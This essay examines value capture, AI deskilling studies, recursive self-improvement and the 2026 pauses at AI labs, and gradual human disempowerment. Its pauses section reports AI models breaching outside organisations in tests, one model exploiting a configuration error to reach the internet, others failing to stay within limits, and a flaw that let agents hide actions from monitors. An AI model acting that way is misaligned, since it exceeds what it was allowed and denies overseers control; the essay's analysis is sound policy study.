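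The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for a change in what people care about. Someone with rich values that are hard to state enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and adopts that version instead. For example, a woman buys a step counter to improve her health and ends up caring about steps. A dean who seeks a higher rank to keep his job is responding to an incentive, but if he comes to think that being a better school means having a higher rank, his values have been captured. Nguyen thinks law school applicants are a clearer case than deans. Choosing a school once made them ask what they wanted from a legal career, and now many just go to the highest-ranked school that will take them. They may have a practical reason, though, if employers also look at the ranking. Nguyen makes a philosophical argument with examples and doesn't measure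 how common value capture is.

In an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), six of ten day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents may have stopped feeling that they owed it to the teachers to be on time, or they may only have learned that nothing terrible happened if they were late. So removing an incentive doesn't completely settle why people's behaviour changed.

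### Do experienced doctors lose skill?

Research on how people adapt to AI tools has mostly studied skill. The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 unassisted examinations from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 points). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000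 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

But the software was not the only change. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), reviewing the study for the American College of Gastroenterology in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly.

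One of the study's figures also makes skill loss less certain. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the 28.4 per cent they had found without it in the earlier period. The gap could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors had lost more skill than the software made up for, or something else lowered the rate, such as healthier patients or a more hurried schedule. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no measure of how rushed the examinations were.

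*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since reported a null result. The trial, described in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the percentage of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

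| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The trial could have missed a small loss, and the inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which might have hidden a loss in their group. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after removal were 0.93 times the odds at the start, with a range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is just outside that range, though the two studies counted different things.

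Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using the software on some days and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegians were tested after they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after doctors stop using the software. In that case the Polish doctors had probably become less attentive, which is closer to a change of behaviour than a loss of skill. The results may also differ because the software did not help the experienced Norwegians, who perhaps never relied on it.

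### Learning with AI

Tools can also keep beginners from gaining the skill that practice would have given them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on mathematics practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without it.

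In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study a new topic and write an essay, with or without AI, and then tested them unaided. Students who had used AI scored higher, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among those who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) that detected neither a later loss nor a lasting benefit. The results seem to depend on whether people still do the thinking themselves, which depends partly on how easy it is to let AI do it. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the help was removed, though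 weaker solvers may also have been more likely to ask.

Part of what people lose may be patience. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants worked on twelve fraction problems with or without AI, then on three more without it. The AI group solved fewer of the last three and skipped more of them. They were unlikely to have forgotten fractions in that time, so they had probably become less willing to struggle. The gap may be exaggerated, because more people dropped out of the group without AI, and the experimenters could not screen out participants who got their early answers from the AI.

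Nearly all these tests took place within minutes or days. Longer-term evidence is mostly weaker. For example, Michael Gerlich's survey of 666 people linked heavier use of AI to weaker critical thinking, but as *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) notes, the finding is a correlation from a single point in time and relies on people's reports of their own thinking.

### Words from chatbots

People may also pick up habits from AI without noticing. Early versions of ChatGPT greatly overused words such as "delve". In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched for these words in 737,083 hours of podcast conversation. They kept only unscripted speech, to exclude people reading out a chatbot's text. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined other words whose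 use had followed the same path before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. There was no such rise in sports podcasts.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar but weaker result in 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common after 2022, five of them significantly, while their synonyms showed no overall change. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the rise, since word use also changes without it.

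Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each thing, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. This is good evidence that the chatbot influenced their word choice, but the experiment covered only minutes, and people also copy each other's words in conversation.

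By the last months of the data, the podcast speakers' use of "delve" had fallen back below its expected level, although their use of "boast" and "meticulous" had not. Newer chatbots used "delve" less, and by then many people knew it as a sign of AI writing, so speakers may have started to avoid it. Either way, replacing "explore" with "delve" doesn't mean that a speaker wants anything different.

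### A target of twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, which he measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which a colleague normally checks before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers were averaging 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

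He and colleagues attribute less than that to AI. Their main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Even that figure is uncertain, because the study covers one company with generous budgets and developers chose when to start using AI. The announcement alone made little difference, but output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer began using AI and kept growing with use.

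As with the washing machine, developers used the saving to produce more. They were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. Checking changed the most. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

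This could be reverse adaptation in an organisation. The company had expected people to read its code, and it relaxed that expectation when its tools produced more than they could read. But it may have valued human review only as a way to catch faults. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so managers could reasonably think AI review served the same end. He et al. warn that this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. It would be stronger evidence that the managers' ends had changed if they kept accepting unread code after it began causing serious trouble.

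The tools made the extra code possible, but an executive set the target and chose what to count, much as a magazine did for the law schools. He could have used the same tools and limited how much code went unread. Researchers have so far documented changes in what people do, and short-term changes in what they can do without the tools, much better than changes in what they want. That may be partly because few have studied whether tools change what people want. None of these AI studies removed a target to see whether people would keep pursuing it.

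## Is AI development driving itself?

An AI company that uses AI to write software puts some of the extra code into the next version of its tools. This is the most literal case of what Ellul called self-augmentation, in which each technical advance prepares the next. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. AI can speed up its own development long before that point, so we need to know how strong the effect is.

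### The gain of a feedback loop

Engineers describe a feedback loop by its gain, which here is the amount of further progress each unit of progress produces. With a gain of ½, an advance of one unit helps researchers make another of half a unit, which helps them make one of a quarter, and so on. The total, 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, approaches 2 but never passes it. For any gain *g* below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *g*) times the first advance, so a gain of 0.9 turns one unit into ten. At a gain of exactly 1, each round adds as much as the one before. Above 1, each round adds more than the last, and the total keeps growing as long as the gain stays above 1.

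Ellul's claim that advances lead to further advances is true of any technology with a gain above zero, which is probably most of them. AI development drives itself only if its gain is at least 1. Below that, the effect of each advance fades, and progress slows unless somebody keeps adding people, chips or money.

### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives unusually detailed figures about the company's own work. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about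 four times as much with the company's newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Its own models made these ratings, which is a reason for caution. In a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) from the same month, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

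These findings are compatible if writing code was only part of what took researchers' time. Suppose coding took half the time and AI made it eight times as fast. The whole job would then take nine-sixteenths as long, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Anthropic ran into a limit of this kind when its engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change. This closely fits Ellul's pattern, since a technique created a problem and the company responded with more of the same technique.

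Anthropic's tests suggest that Claude is strongest when someone else has defined success. In one test, a model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training.

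Claude's ability to choose what to do next is harder to judge. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, then asked its models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated the best April 2026 model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best November 2025 model. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice was good, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

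### Is the gain above one?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out how strong the loop would have to be to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as AI speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for comparing models.

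The calculation starts with a 1 per cent increase in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that this eventually makes training methods 1 per cent more efficient, because research effort and training efficiency had both been roughly tripling each year. The extra efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15 per cent more productive, the higher score adds about 1 per cent to research effort. This matches the initial increase, so the loop has a gain of 1.

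There was almost no direct evidence on how much each point adds to engineers' output, so the estimate is rough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI made no difference to the output of Anthropic's engineers at the time of the earlier model and had quadrupled it by the time of the later one, each point added about 9 per cent. That implies a gain of about 0.6, at which each push from outside would eventually grow to about two and a half times its original size.

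This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If AI had only doubled output, the gain would be about 0.3. But they also cite an estimate that the efficiency of the whole model-building process rises tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still only tripled, the 9 per cent figure would give a gain of about 1.2. Research effort has probably grown faster too, though, which would lower the gain. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

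The best available calculation therefore suggests that AI development is not yet sustaining itself, but the uncertainty is too large to rule out that it is. The gain also seems to be rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over sixteen points may understate the most recent gain.

A gain above 1 might not last either. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If AI produces ideas faster than the company can buy chips to test them, the extra ideas will add less and less. Some improvements also have a limit. If software already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason. They also think an acceleration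 could stay mostly within tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and speed up the wider economy less.

### Money and rivals

If the feedback loop has a gain below 1, it can't sustain AI development without outside inputs, and much of that input is money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025, according to a count reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans further. Boards and executives approve these budgets and could choose to spend less.

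AI development can also form a financial loop, in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to produce better models. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies finance most of their spending from outside investment. For now, the loop depends heavily on what investors expect future models to earn, and those expectations can change much faster than factories or power grids can.

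Some of the industry's suppliers have an interest in its continued growth, as the turbine makers did in Hughes's account of electricity. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees with calls for a slowdown, and UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* observes that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company. But local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

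Competition also affects what companies promise. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In its June essay, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less than a joint one. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A state in the adoption game reasons the same way when it would prefer to abstain but won't do so alone.

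The change is a problem for the view that more careful managers would be enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has tried to put caution before speed, yet it judged that it could not make an unconditional promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) himself blames commercial incentives for making the risks worse. The company also gains commercially from staying in the race, so its argument about less careful rivals may not have been its only reason for the change.

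### The pauses of 2026

Several companies nevertheless held work back later that year. In July, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then let individual projects resume as it secured them. Early in August, OpenAI also found signs that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules.

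For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, until 28 August, and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

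Anthropic's first pause came after a similar failure. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. It halted external hacking tests and, for several weeks, stopped using the training environments it considered riskier. It described these steps on 31 August and released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day.

OpenAI's broadest pause followed on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred. Radar Digital's *OpenAI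 resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days.

Later in October, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

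OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. OpenAI still launched another model, GPT-6 Cyber, early in November, and rated it "critical" for hacking ability, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

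Anthropic announced another delay on 30 November, this time not in response to an incident. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest, so that it could better protect its models against theft and make their behaviour more reliable. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued, that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic said it would delay the start again if its safeguards were not good enough in January.

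Employees had also called for a slower pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, links the idea to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of the leading laboratories. The letter could not stop a training run, so it is weaker evidence of control than the pauses. But it bears on Ellul's claim that the system forms technicians so thoroughly that their judgements express it, because these technicians publicly disagreed with the speed of their own industry. One Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, went further and resigned, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

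### Control or correction?

The pauses show that companies can choose to stop their most advanced training even with rivals close behind, which counts against the strongest version of loss of control. They don't show that anyone can hold back the industry. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, which makes every driver slow down and bans overtaking. But he noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down, so any of them could still overtake.

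The delay was also short. Anthropic estimated in June that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, six weeks is about a third of a doubling, and the loss is less if the smaller-scale research makes up some of the time. Amodei did not intend a long stop. He wrote in September that "Progress will still seem fast", and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees and wants AI research paused as soon as possible. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement.

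Ellul's strict definition of feedback helps to separate repairing damage from changing the decision that led to it. OpenAI did the latter when it barred internet access during training, changing a decision that had let a model get out. But it did not reverse the decision to build models with such abilities. Its remedies also rely on more AI. Automated systems now monitor the models at work, using about a fifth as much computing power as the activity they monitor, and OpenAI expects models soon to do most security work, "including defending against other models".

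Anthropic's other new measure acts directly on the feedback loop. For 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei compares this to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is imperfect, because control rods absorb neutrons and so lower the gain of the chain reaction, whereas a waiting period mainly makes each round take longer. If the gain were above 1, AI would still accelerate, but more slowly, and researchers would have more time to notice a problem and stop.

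Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. The company had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus in October, and it released two new models on 9 November. Its shares, which had started trading on 19 November, rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News, but an important share index added the company the same day, so we can't tell how investors judged the delay.

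Other decisions are better tests of whether a company will accept a loss. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real disadvantage to competitors, though it has an interest in saying so. Tech Trenches also reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei later said this had probably lost it much of a lead of several months. If so, a leading company can give up some of its advantage without a law forcing it to. This doesn't show what it would do if waiting meant falling permanently behind.

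In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. His company's choice in January will be a modest test of this, because a further delay could begin to affect its business in the second half of 2027, when rivals may have newer models to sell.

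## Could institutions come to serve AI systems instead of people?

The pauses of 2026 depended on people inside AI companies who could still order a training run to stop. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose this kind of influence over companies, governments and culture as AI replaces the human work and consent those institutions relied on. They call this loss gradual disempowerment, and argue that it could happen even if no AI system breaks out of its restrictions or tries to seize power.

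### The argument, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, and they see two reasons for this. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people, and the researchers suggest that this may matter more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could do without people.

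A café sells coffee to people who have money, and most of them earn it by working. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60 per cent of national output for over a century. States depend on taxes, soldiers and officials, and the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence pushed rulers to give their subjects more say. Ideas and customs depend on people to pass them on, so beliefs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it.

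The second premise is that AI can supply what people now supply. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move to. Firms that kept people in charge would then lose to firms that didn't, and states would face the same pressure from rival states. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to have, so AI would replace them sooner.

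Third, institutions that need people less will face less pressure to respond to them. The main evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tax their people lightly. The Gulf monarchies fit the pattern, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. A 2001 statistical study by Michael Ross reported that oil wealth makes countries less democratic, but a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over much longer periods, found that it does not. Even an oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries, so none of these cases shows what happens when that need disappears.

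The last premise is that a loss in one domain speeds up losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and win rules that make them even richer. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but control a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, automated firms outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

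The group published a version at a machine-learning conference under the title *Position* (2025). The label is fair because its case is based on reasoning and historical parallels, not new measurements.

### A state that stops needing wages

An example shows where the argument depends on assumptions. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 80 from taxes on wages and 20 from taxes on company profits. It spends 10 on schools and clinics. Without them, wages and the tax on them would be a fifth lower, so the spending protects 16 of revenue and leaves the government 6 better off.

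Automated firms then take over most of the work. Taxes on wages now bring in 20 and taxes on profits 120. The government is richer than before, but the same schools and clinics now protect only 4 of revenue, which is 6 less than they cost. A general strike used to threaten at least 80 per cent of the government's revenue, but taxes on wages now supply only 14 per cent. The share from company profits has risen from 20 to 86 per cent, so the government has far more reason to heed those companies' threats to move abroad.

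| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| AI does most paid work, and new jobs don't replace the old ones | Assumption about AI |
| The government manages to tax the automated firms | Assumption about tax law |
| Schools and clinics no longer pay for themselves | Follows from the figures |
| The government cuts them | Assumption about what moves governments |
| Firms use their weight to stop voters from reversing the cuts | Assumption about the firms' owners |

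The fourth step is the most doubtful. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, largely because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners earned this support by working and have children who still work. That may be part of the explanation, but the example suggests that votes give people some influence even when they no longer work.

People who are needed can also be treated badly. Plantation owners in the American South depended entirely on enslaved workers, who had almost no power over them. People seem to have influence when they can withhold something useful, which requires some freedom. The argument is therefore most convincing for groups that now get their way by threatening to stop work.

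### Reshaped or no longer needed

Ellul and Winner described people whom the system keeps and reshapes. Ellul's exhausted worker goes to the cinema and can then face another day, and the continuous factories he described could run only if everyone in them was reliable. A system like that has to keep its workers fit to work, which gives them some protection and, if they act together, some power. In gradual disempowerment, the system no longer needs them, so they lose both. Reverse adaptation also needs people, because it changes their ends.

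The two accounts could describe successive stages. People might first get used to AI advisers and companions, and only later discover that few institutions still need humans. Existing experiments on AI users provide evidence about the first stage at most.

Ellul thought technicians' judgements merely express the system, which implies that replacing them with machines would matter little. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, regard human staff as a safeguard because they can refuse orders. There is some historical support for this view. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

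In *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, Heystee (2023) argues that technological society is already out of control, meaning that it works against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to bring it back in line with them. The article applies Ellul's ideas to warnings about "rogue" AI from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Heystee objects to the word "rogue" because it suggests an enemy, when most people take part willingly because schools and workplaces teach them to value efficiency. Heystee also objects that Bostrom's proposals assume a particular machine that somebody could confine or reprogram, whereas nobody can switch off a whole way of organising society.

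Heystee is right that an obedient AI could still serve a purpose that nobody chose after reflection. But the article shows at most that efficiency guides many decisions, and people often benefit from efficient hospitals and farms. By the article's own definition, Heystee would also have to show that the result works against people. Heystee expected the forces behind AI to continue despite calls for a pause, but the events of 2026 partly contradict this.

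Heystee's view also conflicts with the first premise of gradual disempowerment, because people who have already lost control have less of it left to lose. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, raises the related objection that the argument relies on institutions responding well enough today for people to correct them, and that if they don't, the rest of the argument needs re-examining. Kulveit and colleagues say they don't claim that institutions are just or satisfy everyone, only that AI threatens whatever responsiveness exists. This narrower claim supports their diagnosis better than it supports any remedy that relies on today's voters and regulators.

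### Can people keep their claims without working?

People who lose their wages may still have an income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of online notes that its author calls very rough, argues that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people and can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Competition also doesn't obviously require an AI to own anything, since a person can compete by telling an AI to make as much money as possible for its owner.

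The author therefore expects power to pass to a few people. The author estimates that well-behaved AI leaving every human without power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

For most people, that would still be a great loss. The poorer half of American households own only about 2.5 per cent of the country's household wealth, so they would depend on taxes paid by others. Alaska gives some idea of how secure that support might be. Every year since 1982, the state has paid nearly all residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, whether or not they work. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the cut was legal.

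Kulveit commented on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would depend more on the state, because the state enforces both property and taxation. The author asked why their dependence would increase, since property already depends entirely on the state. Another commenter gave a good answer: a worker who loses her savings can still earn, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

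Owners can also fall behind. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. If a family's holdings grow by 5 per cent a year while the economy grows by 20 per cent, after twenty years the family is 2.7 times as rich, but its share of the economy has fallen to about 7 per cent of what it was. To avoid this, ordinary owners would need returns close to those of the fastest-growing firms. The same commenter pointed out that in 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

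Kulveit doubts that formal power will remain effective. He cites Britain's tax authority, which still collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say over it. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after a war with Parliament, and James II was driven from the throne. Their power also went to other people, who had money and soldiers. British history therefore shows that a legal title can outlast the power behind it, but not that power can pass to something no person controls.

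### Slow adoption and human control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) doubt that AI will replace people so completely. They compare it to electricity and expect its economic effects to take decades, because companies have to build products with new methods and organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners took about forty years to gain much from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control. They think more and more jobs will consist of instructing AI and checking its work, and that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using.

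Their point about speed is compatible with gradual disempowerment, which doesn't have to happen by any particular date. A slow change would give people more time to respond, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the problem until its effects are easier to see. Kulveit disagrees in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, arguing that by the time AI is capable enough to solve the problem, weaker AI will already have changed the companies and governments that decide whose interests AI serves.

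The disagreement about control is deeper. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to lose to firms without it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect the careless firms to lose. The experience of the software company that set out to double its output partly supports each view, since people reviewed a smaller share of the code but developers did not have to undo a larger share of it.

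### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the risks worse. People appear in them mostly as onlookers, although disruptive technologies have often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites' attacks on textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Jedlička also thinks these scenarios wrongly assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, though the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI, possibly before it exists.

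Developers have cancelled some data-centre projects because of local opposition, which supports Jedlička's point about resistance. But his historical examples also fit the argument he criticises. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI after a 148-day strike, and strikes work because employers need the strikers. The Luddites had less bargaining power because new machines had made their skills less valuable, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against them. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect states to use AI to predict and suppress it. Jedlička concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power.

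Differences between countries help only if the more cautious ones can survive. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up part of AI's economic benefit to protect their people's say, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. This is the selection mechanism Dafoe describes, and Japan's long isolation shows that it can take centuries to work.

Kulveit's general reply to critics, in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, is that they keep moving the problem to another institution. If he says people will lose their wages, they answer that the state will redistribute money. If he says the state will need people less, they appeal to democratic culture, and if he says culture may drift too, they go back to the economy or the state. This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on a single institution. But institutions can also help repair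 one another, as when voters who still control a government make it tax firms and protect independent news. Kulveit needs a reason to expect the damage to spread faster than the repairs. If he counts every remedy as another part of the problem, his argument will be as hard to refute as Ellul's.

### What would count as evidence?

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of national output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money AI spends without supervision, and how much popular culture people still produce. If labour's share stayed near 60 per cent while AI spread through the economy, the premise that AI replaces workers would look wrong, whereas a long fall would support it. But most of these figures measure how much AI does, and an institution could use a lot of AI and still do what people want.

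A more informative test would compare countries, or American states, whose revenue shifts from wages to automated firms at different speeds. If the argument is right, governments where the shift is faster will more often ignore majorities, cut services that raise people's earnings, and wait out strikes that would once have forced them to negotiate. If majorities still got their way as often as before, ten or twenty years after wages stopped providing most of the revenue, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

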